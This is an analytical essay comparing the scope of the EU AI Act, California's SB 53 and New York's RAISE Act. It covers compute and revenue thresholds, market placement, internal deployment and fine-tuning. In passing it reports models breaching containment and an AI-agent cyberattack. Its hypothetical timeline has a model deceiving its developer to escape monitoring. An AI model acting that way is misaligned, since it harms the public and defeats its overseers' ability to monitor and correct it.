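By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any designation under the AI Act or any qualified alert, and it does not appear to have published the list. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, and its page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert. The panel could still have issued one without any announcement, because the rules on what it must make public do not specifically mention alerts. Without a list, outsiders have to work out which models are in the upper tier from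 estimates of training compute and what the companies disclose.

The alert system is also very new. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. At a special meeting on 9 October, the panel discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI.

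The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel had contributed since October to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. At the meeting, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and its priorities for scientific advice, and invited them to propose topics. Members also discussed the scope of their first work on model evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission's account does not mention a search for capable models below the compute threshold, although the panel's role includes advising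 on classification.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That Act is a separate law on online services, and the designation does not put any OpenAI model in the AI Act's upper tier.

### No equivalent power in California or New York

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official designate an individual model below the line. Both hypothetical models used one-twentieth of the 10^26 operations that the states require, so neither would count as a frontier model in California or New York, even with frontier benchmark scores or 60 million users. If the popular model earned its developer $2 billion a year, the developer would still fall outside both laws unless it had also trained, or begun to train, a model above the line.

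The American state laws are easier for developers to apply because a company can tell from its own training records and accounts whether they cover it. In the EU, a small company with an efficient model cannot be sure that the Commission will not designate that model.

In exchange for that certainty, the states cannot respond quickly to an exception. California's annual review of its definitions can lead to recommendations, but only the legislature can act on them. If state officials became convinced that the efficient model could help someone build a biological weapon, they could not use SB 53 to make its developer publish a safety framework or report incidents.

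## The Californian and New York tests: 10^26 operations and $500 million

California and New York define the developers they cover in almost the same words. Both use "frontier model" for a model and "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" for companies. A company can be a frontier developer without being a large one, and most of the models it sells may not be frontier models.

### What makes a model a frontier model

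A frontier model must first be a foundation model. SB 53 and New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which contains the wording that will apply from January, define this as a model that the developer trained on a broad data set and designed for "generality of output", and that can adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather falls outside both laws, however much compute it took. The EU's test is whether a model "displays significant generality", which depends on what the finished model can do, while the state definitions also consider what the developer meant to build. The difference might matter for a model that a company built only to write code but that turned out to be good at many other things.

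The model must also have taken more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Developers can do some of the training arithmetic with whole numbers, so counting only floating-point operations would leave a small gap.

Under both statutes, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". The count therefore carries over from one version to the next. Suppose a lab pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then improves it twice with reinforcement learning:

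Version 1: 7 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25 operations

Version 2, built on version 1: 9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

Version 2 is a frontier model and version 1 is not, even though the second round of training was no bigger than the first. The law firm Cooley also notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* that post-training can take a model across the threshold when pre-training alone did not. The clause is harder to apply when somebody else trained the preceding model.

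The European Commission lists what counts toward the total, gives two methods of estimation and allows a 30 percent margin of error. Neither state statute contains anything similar. Under the Commission's rules, a lab that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations on training and another 10^25 on generating private training data would add the two and get 1.05 × 10^26. Under the state laws, it is unclear whether "computing for the original training run" covers generating the data. The statutes list only what the total "shall include", which leaves room for a broad reading, so a lab that close to the threshold would probably assume it had crossed it if it were cautious.

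### Who is a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations of compute on it.

The laws refer to intention so that they can cover a developer from the first day of a training run, before the model has passed 10^26 operations and become a frontier model. A lab that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer at once, perhaps months before it has anything to release. If it had planned only 8 × 10^25 and decided halfway through to continue to 1.2 × 10^26, it would presumably become a frontier developer when it changed the plan.

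A company that has not begun training a frontier model is outside both laws, even if it has ordered the chips, hired the researchers and announced the model. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes a broader test, under which a frontier developer is someone who has trained, "or plans to train", a frontier model. The enacted wording does not include developers that only plan to train one.

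It is less clear how a company stops being a frontier developer. A lab that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations but abandons it after 3 × 10^25 has initiated the training, but it seems to lose the status because it has not used enough compute and no longer intends to. A lab that finished such a run "has trained" a frontier model, and neither law has a provision that ends its status. It could switch entirely to small models and remain a frontier developer, though it would have few duties left.

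Neither law requires a company to tell the state that it has become a frontier developer. New York's registration scheme covers only large frontier developers. A smaller lab could be months into its first qualifying training run without any official knowing, and the first public sign might be the report it publishes when it releases the model.

The compute also has to be the developer's own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's guide, concludes that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A software company could pay an AI lab hundreds of millions of dollars a year for access to its models and still have no duties under either law.

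The compute test is harder to apply to joint projects. If two labs train a model together and contribute 6 × 10^25 operations each, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither lab has used enough compute by itself to be a frontier developer. New York defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the two labs could count as one person there. SB 53 does not define "person", so a Californian court would have to look elsewhere to decide whether they do.

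### A frontier developer's smaller models

The law classes a company as a frontier developer, but most of the duties concern particular models. A company might have a flagship model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a mid-size model at 4 × 10^25 and a small one at 5 × 10^24. The flagship makes the company a frontier developer, so the company must publish a transparency report when it releases the flagship and report critical safety incidents involving that model. Neither duty applies to the other two models, even if the mid-size one has ten times as many users. In the EU, the mid-size model would normally also be in the upper tier, because it is above 10^25.

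A large company's heavier duties are also limited to its frontier models. Its framework has to cover those models, and the summaries it sends to the state concern its internal use of them.

California encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a side-by-side chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, that New York left this provision out.

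California's whistleblower rules are an exception to this pattern. They are in the state's Labor Code and have their own definition of catastrophic risk, which in AGORA's copy refers to any "foundation model". Suppose an engineer on the company's safety team has good reason to think that the mid-size model could give someone expert help in releasing a nerve agent that would kill hundreds of people. The company is barred from retaliating against her for telling the Attorney General, although it has no duty to report anything about that model.

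### The $500 million test

The size test counts the "annual gross revenues" of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is what a business takes in before it subtracts its costs, so a lab that sells $600 million of AI services meets the test even if it loses $3 billion. Money from investors does not count as revenue, and neither does a high valuation. Revenue from outside AI and from outside the state does count. Neither law adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation.

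An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. That covers parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. The definition is meant to stop a rich group from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work into a separate company with little revenue of its own.

Suppose a retail group with $60 billion in yearly sales owns an AI lab that brings in $40 million and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The lab is a large frontier developer because all of the group's sales, including groceries, count toward its total. The duties fall on the lab, which trained the model, and not on the group's supermarkets, which have not trained any models and so are not frontier developers.

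If the group sells the lab to its managers in March, it is unclear whether the lab still counts as large for the rest of that year. Its revenue last year was far above $500 million if the affiliates it had then are included, but $40 million if only its current affiliates are, and it may now have none. The test is based on what the developer and its affiliates "had" in that year, which slightly favours counting the former parent, but neither law addresses the point. By the following January the lab will probably have dropped to the lighter duties, unless it was sold late enough for some of the group's revenue to count again.

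A start-up that has raised $4 billion, had $30 million in revenue last year and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one. Its revenue is below $500 million, although it is well funded and used more compute than the retail group's lab.

This could change if one of its investors controls it. If a cloud computing company with $100 billion in sales owns most of the start-up's shares, the cloud company is an affiliate and the start-up is large. If the cloud company owns 30 percent, has a board seat and can veto some decisions, the answer depends on what "control" means, which neither statute defines. Whether the start-up has to publish a safety framework could then depend on the details of a shareholders' agreement that the public will probably never see.

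If a lab takes in $300 million in 2026 and its revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in August, it remains below the revenue threshold for the rest of 2027, because the test for that year uses 2026 revenue.

| Year | Revenue that year | Revenue in the preceding year | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $900 million | $300 million | No |
| 2028 | $450 million | $900 million | Yes |
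| 2029 | $700 million | $450 million | No |

AI companies often quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, but the test does not use that figure. It uses the previous year's revenue, and this lag can matter a lot in a fast-growing industry. A lab that sold nothing in 2026 and took in $5 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties throughout 2027. The advantage of a backward-looking test is that a company normally knows its status when the year begins, though one very close to $500 million may have to wait for its December accounts.

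Neither law gives newly large developers a grace period. The lab in the table would need a published framework on 1 January 2028, though it would have known since August that this was coming. It would not have to redo the transparency reports for models it released in 2027, because that duty arises on release. But its new framework would have to apply to its frontier models generally, including the older ones.

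### Which duties depend on size

SB 53 and New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, divide the duties between the two groups in nearly the same way.

| Duty | Who has it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model: contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer | Both |
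| Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Both |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk | Every frontier developer | Both |
| Explain redactions in the documents it publishes and keep the originals for five years | Every frontier developer | Both |
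| Not retaliate against or silence safety staff who report serious dangers, and tell them their rights | Every frontier developer | California |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, review it every year, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Large only | Both |
| Add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators to its transparency reports | Large only | Both |
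| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months | Large only | Both |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework | Large only | Both |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for concerns, with monthly updates to whoever used it | Large only | California |
| File a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the scheme's costs | Large only | New York |

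The basic transparency report contains almost nothing about safety. The well-funded start-up could release its 3 × 10^26 model with a web page that lists an email address, the release date, twelve languages, text and images, "general assistance" and a ban on illegal use. It would not have to test whether the model could help with biological weapons, or say whether it had done so. The rule against misleading statements applies only if the company chooses to make a statement. The most substantial information the state will receive from a smaller frontier developer is therefore in its incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong.

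The New York state office that receives disclosure statements must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed one, so the public will see which companies accept that they meet the test. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the office had opened registration and that companies must register by 1 January 2027. California has no such register, and no list will show who the smaller frontier developers are.

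### Who can be fined

The civil penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer could hide a critical safety incident without risking either penalty. SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) lists the same four failures.

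The other remedies do little to fill this gap. Gluck's chart lists court orders as a further remedy in New York, but the codified section provides only for money penalties and rules out lawsuits by private individuals. California's protections against retaliation help only if an employee comes forward, though they are fairly favourable to employees who sue. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can also order the company to pay her legal fees.

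New York also has a smaller penalty, of $1,000 a day, for failing to file the disclosure statement. The clause applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that the Act does not define, so it could be read as covering companies below the $500 million threshold. This looks like a drafting error, because only large frontier developers have to file the statement.

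More general laws may still apply to a smaller frontier developer. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, and California's unfair competition law allows the Attorney General to act against business practices that break other laws. He used that law and public nuisance law to sue OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by its AI agents, according to the cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He might similarly be able to treat a small developer's breach of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice. The developer would presumably answer that the legislature deliberately limited SB 53's penalties to large developers.

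### Whether revenue is a sensible test

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's legislature split the duties so that the strictest fall on "better-resourced" developers and every frontier developer has some minimum duties. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The bill's backers raised it to $500 million in the last round of amendments, which the committee describes as a response to opponents.

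Not all of those opponents wanted a higher threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the bill should look at "model risk, not developer size", because small companies can also build powerful models. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their letter wrongly described the bill as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, overlooking the lighter duties for other developers above 10^26 operations.

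The governor's own experts also supported their position. The working group that Newsom commissioned after his SB 1047 veto had cautioned that customary tests based on a developer's characteristics might "inadvertently ignore key players" and might also cover big companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 could still miss important developers, but it mostly avoids the second problem. A bank with $20 billion in revenue has no duties under the Act unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations, which goes beyond experimenting.

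Anthropic, an AI developer that supported the bill, wrote that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. That is a good argument for the compute threshold but a weaker one for the revenue test, which affects only companies that have trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations.

Such companies are not small in any ordinary sense. With the chip speed and 50 percent utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its example, 10^26 operations take:

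10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 56 million chip-hours

At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $112 million for a single run, excluding salaries, failed experiments and other costs. The start-up's 3 × 10^26 model would cost about $337 million. Writing a safety framework takes skilled people and some time, but a company with a training budget like that can afford them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A company with $4 billion in the bank fits that description, but it is not a "large frontier developer" if its annual revenue is $500 million or less.

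Revenue still has some advantages as a test. Companies already calculate it, and outsiders can often estimate it, while training costs are usually secret. It also roughly indicates how many people pay to use a developer's models, and a lab with few customers has fewer ways to cause harm through its models. But both laws include a model escaping its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, and that could happen before a lab has any customers.

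The EU's upper tier has no revenue test, so the start-up would have the full upper-tier duties once it placed its model on the Union market.

### New York's first version

New York originally used spending instead of revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a "large developer" as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. It set no lighter duties for developers outside this definition.

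"Frontier model" also meant something different. A model could qualify in one of two ways:

- Its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute.
- A developer distilled it from a model of that kind and spent more than $5 million on compute for the student.

The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices when training began. A company that owned its chips had to use those prices even if its own costs were lower. Failed runs and earlier experiments did not count.

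Together, these definitions made the $100 million spending total redundant for most developers, because anyone who had trained a model costing more than $100 million had already exceeded it. The total mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A company that made ten such models at $11 million each would have been a large developer, even if someone else owned the larger models they were distilled from.

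The cost test also depended on the price of computing, so the law would have exempted larger and larger models as chip time got cheaper. With the same chips and utilisation as before, a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations costs $100 million if chip time costs about $1.78 an hour. At $1 an hour, the same model would cost $56 million, and a developer would need nearly 1.8 × 10^26 operations before the law applied.

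On 6 January 2026, sponsors introduced the amendment that Governor Hochul had negotiated, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's first version was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it in December 2025, and Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026) marks its scope section as effective on 19 March. So the spending test was apparently in force for eight days, until she signed the amendment on 27 March.

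Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing the group of large developers. That is right for start-ups, but the new definitions also cover some companies that the old ones left out.

| Hypothetical company | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $30 million in revenue that spent $337 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | All duties | Lighter duties |
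| Company that spent $120 million distilling other developers' frontier models and has trained nothing above 10^26 | All duties | None |
| Company with a $150 million model above 10^26 operations that only forecasts the weather | All duties | None |
| Group with $60 billion in revenue that trained a general model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million | None | All duties |
| Start-up halfway through its first run, planned at 2 × 10^26 operations | None | Lighter duties |

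The loss of the distillation rule probably matters most. It was the only part of these American definitions aimed at small models that inherit the abilities of large ones. It would have covered a student model trained with a small fraction of 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $5 million. Under the amended law, a developer can distil its best model into a smaller one below the 10^26 threshold and owe no transparency report for it, however capable it is.

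New York also dropped a rule from the first version of its law that passed a developer's responsibilities to the buyer when the developer transferred all of its intellectual property rights in a frontier model. The amended law defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so a company that sells its only frontier model remains a frontier developer, and a buyer that has never trained one does not become one. The legislature did consider such sales, because a large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". But a buyer that runs the model and never trains one above 10^26 operations itself seems to have no duties under either state's law.

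## Where and when the duties attach: release, internal use and territory

A developer that passes every compute threshold can still have few or no duties until it releases the model or uses it internally. The EU's duties depend mainly on whether the developer supplies the model to the EU market. In California and New York, some duties start when training begins and others when the model gets its first outside customer. Large developers there also have duties for models that only their own staff use.

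### Placing a model on the Union market

Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines placing a model on the market as making it available on the Union market for the first time, and making it available as supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be free, so a company that gives away a chatbot to attract customers has still placed the underlying model on the market.

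A developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there, in almost any form. The European Commission's examples include a download, a cloud service, a phone app and an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. If a lab opens its API to the EU in March and launches an app there in June, it places the model on the market in March.

A lab with no staff or servers in Europe still comes under the EU AI Act once it sells access there. It must first appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the Union. According to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, deals with the AI Office, and must end the arrangement if the provider breaks the rules. The Act exempts some open-source models from the need for a representative, but not models in the upper tier.

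A model can also reach the Union market through another company's product. Suppose an American lab sells access to its model to an American software company, which builds it into a product sold in Spain. In the Commission's view, the model is on the Union market from the day the product is, and the lab is its provider. If the lab has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", the software company becomes the provider instead. A lab that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has to write this exclusion into its terms, even if it has no European customers of its own. A customer that ignores those terms could take on upper-tier duties for a model it did not train and may not be able to examine.

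Only models placed on the Union market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Releases elsewhere do not count, so a model that went on sale in the United States in May 2025 and in Europe that September had to comply from September. The Commission applies the 2027 deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, so an update built on the same pre-training run seems to keep it. The Commission also does not expect providers to retrain these older models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. The EU's July 2026 amendments did not move the deadline. The delays listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concern high-risk systems and the watermarking of AI-generated content.

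### Research before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exception. Taken alone, these provisions suggest that a provider has no duties before that point.

Under the EU AI Act, some duties for the upper tier, general-purpose models with systemic risk, apply before release. The Commission expects notice before the large pre-training run begins. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*.

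These provisions probably make most sense together if the duties apply to models intended for the Union market, starting while those models are in development. When the duties began in August 2025, the Commission asked for notice from companies that were training or planning upper-tier models "with a view to placing the model on the market", which supports this reading. A lab with no plans to place a model on the Union market would then have nothing to notify.

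The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a lab that gives an unfinished model to thousands of European users as a test would have trouble relying on the exclusion.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. A company can also keep a model in-house permanently, perhaps to help build the next one.

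Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But in the next sentence, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It is unclear whether this removes the exemption for such models or only stresses how important their duties are once they apply.

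The Commission's guidelines apply the exemption in reverse, so a model counts as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A lab that used an unreleased model to screen every message to its European chatbot would probably meet the first condition, and one that used it to sort job applications in Berlin would probably meet the second. It is much less clear whether using a model to write code for a future product is "essential" to providing that product.

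Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. The main argument that it does not is based on the wording of Article 2, which applies to providers that place *models* on the market, and to those that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. The drafters therefore had a term for internal use and did not apply it to models.

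Pistillo's main reply is that, under another sentence in Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Employees usually use a model through a coding tool or chat interface with access to files and other software, and that combination is a system. If a lab gives such a tool to its engineers in Dublin, it has arguably put a system into service for its own use in the Union, and so has placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weak models but not those built on the strongest.

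The weakness of this argument is that if every internal tool put its model on the market, the recital's exemption for purely internal processes would cover little. The sentence about systemic risk helps somewhat, since one could keep the exemption for ordinary models and deny it to upper-tier ones. But both the exemption and that sentence come from a recital, which can help explain an article but cannot override it. Pistillo makes the same objection to a broad reading of a different recital. The argument that an internal tool puts its model on the market seems plausible for an upper-tier model that staff in the EU use every day, and the Commission could adopt it, but a provider would have a reasonable case against it in court.

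The argument is weaker still if the developer has no staff in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers outside the Union if people use their system's output inside it, which might include research results that an American team sends to colleagues in Paris. However, that clause concerns systems, and the upper-tier duties apply to providers of models.

A lab might also claim that it uses its internal model only for science. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", with no time limit. Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation that considers the scale and purpose of the research. Under that test, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study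 the problem, but not a model that improves the company's own training methods. He admits that scale is a doubtful guide, since some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. In any case, a lab that always meant to sell its model could hardly claim that science was its sole purpose.

### Before and after deployment in the states

California and New York deal with internal use directly. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a qualifying training run, and from then on it must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The transparency report is due later, when the developer "deploys" the model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define deploying as giving a third party access to a frontier model to use, change, copy or combine with other software.

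Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A lab can therefore send its model to outside safety testers without publishing anything. A preview for fifty paying customers is harder to fit into this exception, because the customers mainly want to use the model. Neither law defines "third party", so it is unclear whether a parent company counts as one.

Deployment outside the United States also counts. If a Californian lab launched a model in Japan first, its transparency report would be due by the Japanese launch.

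Large frontier developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and how they review their risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The laws do not define extensive use.

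Large developers can submit their internal-use summaries on a reasonable schedule other than every three months. In California they only have to inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York the state office has to agree. Both states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public records requests.

The quality of these summaries depends largely on the company, because the duty is to summarise "any assessment" and neither law prescribes what an assessment must contain. A company whose framework promises thorough tests before internal use would break the law if it skipped them, while one with a vaguer framework might have little to summarise.

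A smaller frontier developer does not have to assess internal use, but it must report critical safety incidents, which can happen before release. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

### New York's limits and California's silence

The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if its development, deployment or operation takes place "in whole or in part" in New York, while SB 53 has no such clause. If a lab trained a model in Texas with 2 × 10^26 operations and sold it only to Texan hospitals, the RAISE Act would not apply. SB 53 would apply on its wording, although a court might well read a territorial limit into it.

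New York's clause will exclude few commercial models. A model probably meets the "in part" requirement as soon as customers in New York can use it online. A lab that never releases its model could also meet it if some of its researchers work in Manhattan.

The RAISE Act's scope clause may matter more in court. Courts have inferred from Congress's power under the US Constitution to regulate trade between the states that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that the RAISE Act may be more likely than SB 53 to survive a challenge on this ground, because it requires a link to the state. That seems right, but a challenger could still object that New York imposes duties on a Californian company because it has a few users in the state, and the scope clause does not resolve that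 objection.

New York's exemption for accredited colleges and universities in the state applies only "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. A university that sold access to its model would presumably lose the exemption for that activity. A second exception covers Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. New York's definition of "person" also seems to leave out government bodies, because it ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". SB 53 has no university exception, so a Californian university that trained a frontier model would apparently have a frontier developer's duties. This is unlikely to come up soon, because a qualifying run would cost more than $100 million.

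### One model under all three laws

Consider an American lab with offices in San Francisco and New York, none in Europe, and well over $500 million in yearly revenue. It has never trained a frontier model before. In February 2027 it settles on a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and it intends from the start to sell the model in Europe eventually. It has 60,000 chips of the kind in the Commission's example, running at half their peak speed:

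3 × 10^26 ÷ (60,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days

Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP within four days and 10^26 after 39 days. After training, the lab uses the model internally for four months, then sells access in the United States and, three months later, in Europe.

| Date | Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Lab estimates the run's compute | None yet | Notice to the Commission due by 1 March |
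| 1 March 2027 | Training starts | Framework published; rule against misleading statements and Californian whistleblower duties begin; disclosure statement already filed in New York | Risk assessment during development, on the Commission's reading |
| 9 April 2027 | Total passes 10^26 | Incident reporting clearly applies | No change |
| 1 July 2027 | Internal use starts | Internal-use risk managed under the framework; first summary due around 1 October | Risk assessment continues |
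| 10 September 2027 | Lab discovers that the model has deceived it to escape monitoring, a critical safety incident | Report due by 13 September in New York and 25 September in California | Unclear before release |
| 1 November 2027 | US sales start | Transparency report due, with risk assessment summaries | No change if the model stays out of Europe |
| 1 February 2028 | European sales start | No new report unless the lab has substantially modified the model | All upper-tier duties apply; representative appointed and evaluations done beforehand |

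The first deadline is European, although the lab enters the European market last. Some of the state dates are uncertain. Neither state law specifies when the first three-month period for internal-use summaries begins, so the table counts from the start of internal use. Incident reporting may also apply before 9 April, but both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and this model has not been trained with that many before that day.

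The EU dates depend heavily on the lab's plans. If it did not consider selling in Europe until January 2028, it would seem to have no EU duties before then. The two-week notice period would presumably start when it decided to sell there, but Article 52 ties the period to the compute threshold, which the model passed ten months earlier. The lab would also have only a few weeks to complete its evaluations and documentation and choose a representative. A company that already sells its other models in Europe would find it hard to convince the Commission that it had never considered selling this one there.

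The European date could arrive earlier than the lab plans. If an American customer starts selling a product built on the model in Germany on 1 December 2027, the lab has placed the model on the Union market that day, two months ahead of schedule, unless its terms clearly exclude the EU. If the lab had a team in Paris that used the model through an internal coding tool from 1 July 2027, the date would be seven months ahead of schedule under Pistillo's argument.

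If the lab instead kept the model in-house permanently, and no European staff or customers relied on it, the lab would probably have no continuing EU duties. It would never have to publish a transparency report for the model in California or New York, but its framework would still have to cover the model, and it would have to send both states its internal-use summaries and incident reports.

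## Companies that fine-tune someone else's model

Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many can take a finished one and train it further. A legal publisher might fine-tune a general model on contracts, and a software company might use reinforcement learning to make one better at programming. The European Commission calls companies that do this downstream modifiers and has published a numerical rule for when they take on a provider's duties. California and New York have a single clause on the subject, which could be read in two ways.

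### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Recital 97 says only that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

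The line therefore moves with the size of the base model. For bases trained with 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it falls at:

2 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP

5 × 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

A company that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning on the smaller base model has matched the original training compute, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. If it uses the same amount on the larger one, it adds only 4 percent and has no duties as a model provider, although it almost certainly ends up with the more capable model. At the hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, a company could spend about $7 million modifying the smaller model before reaching the threshold, and about $187 million on the larger one.

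The Commission chose a relative threshold because modifying a model usually means training it on more data, and the same data takes more compute on a model with more parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and one with 2 trillion parameters and 42 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^26. A third of the training data would be 11 trillion tokens for the first and 14 trillion for the second, so the two thresholds are close when measured in data.

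That is a reasonable argument for ordinary fine-tuning. It works less well for reinforcement learning, where a company can spend most of its compute on repeated attempts at a fairly small set of tasks. It also has little to do with danger, since adding 10 percent to the training of one of the world's best models may matter more for public safety than doubling the training of a mediocre one.

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the April draft of the guidelines, proposed a fixed cutoff for each tier at a third of that tier's threshold, regardless of the size of the base model. The final version is far more lenient for companies that modify large models.

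| Training compute of the base | Modifier's line in the April draft | Modifier's line since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

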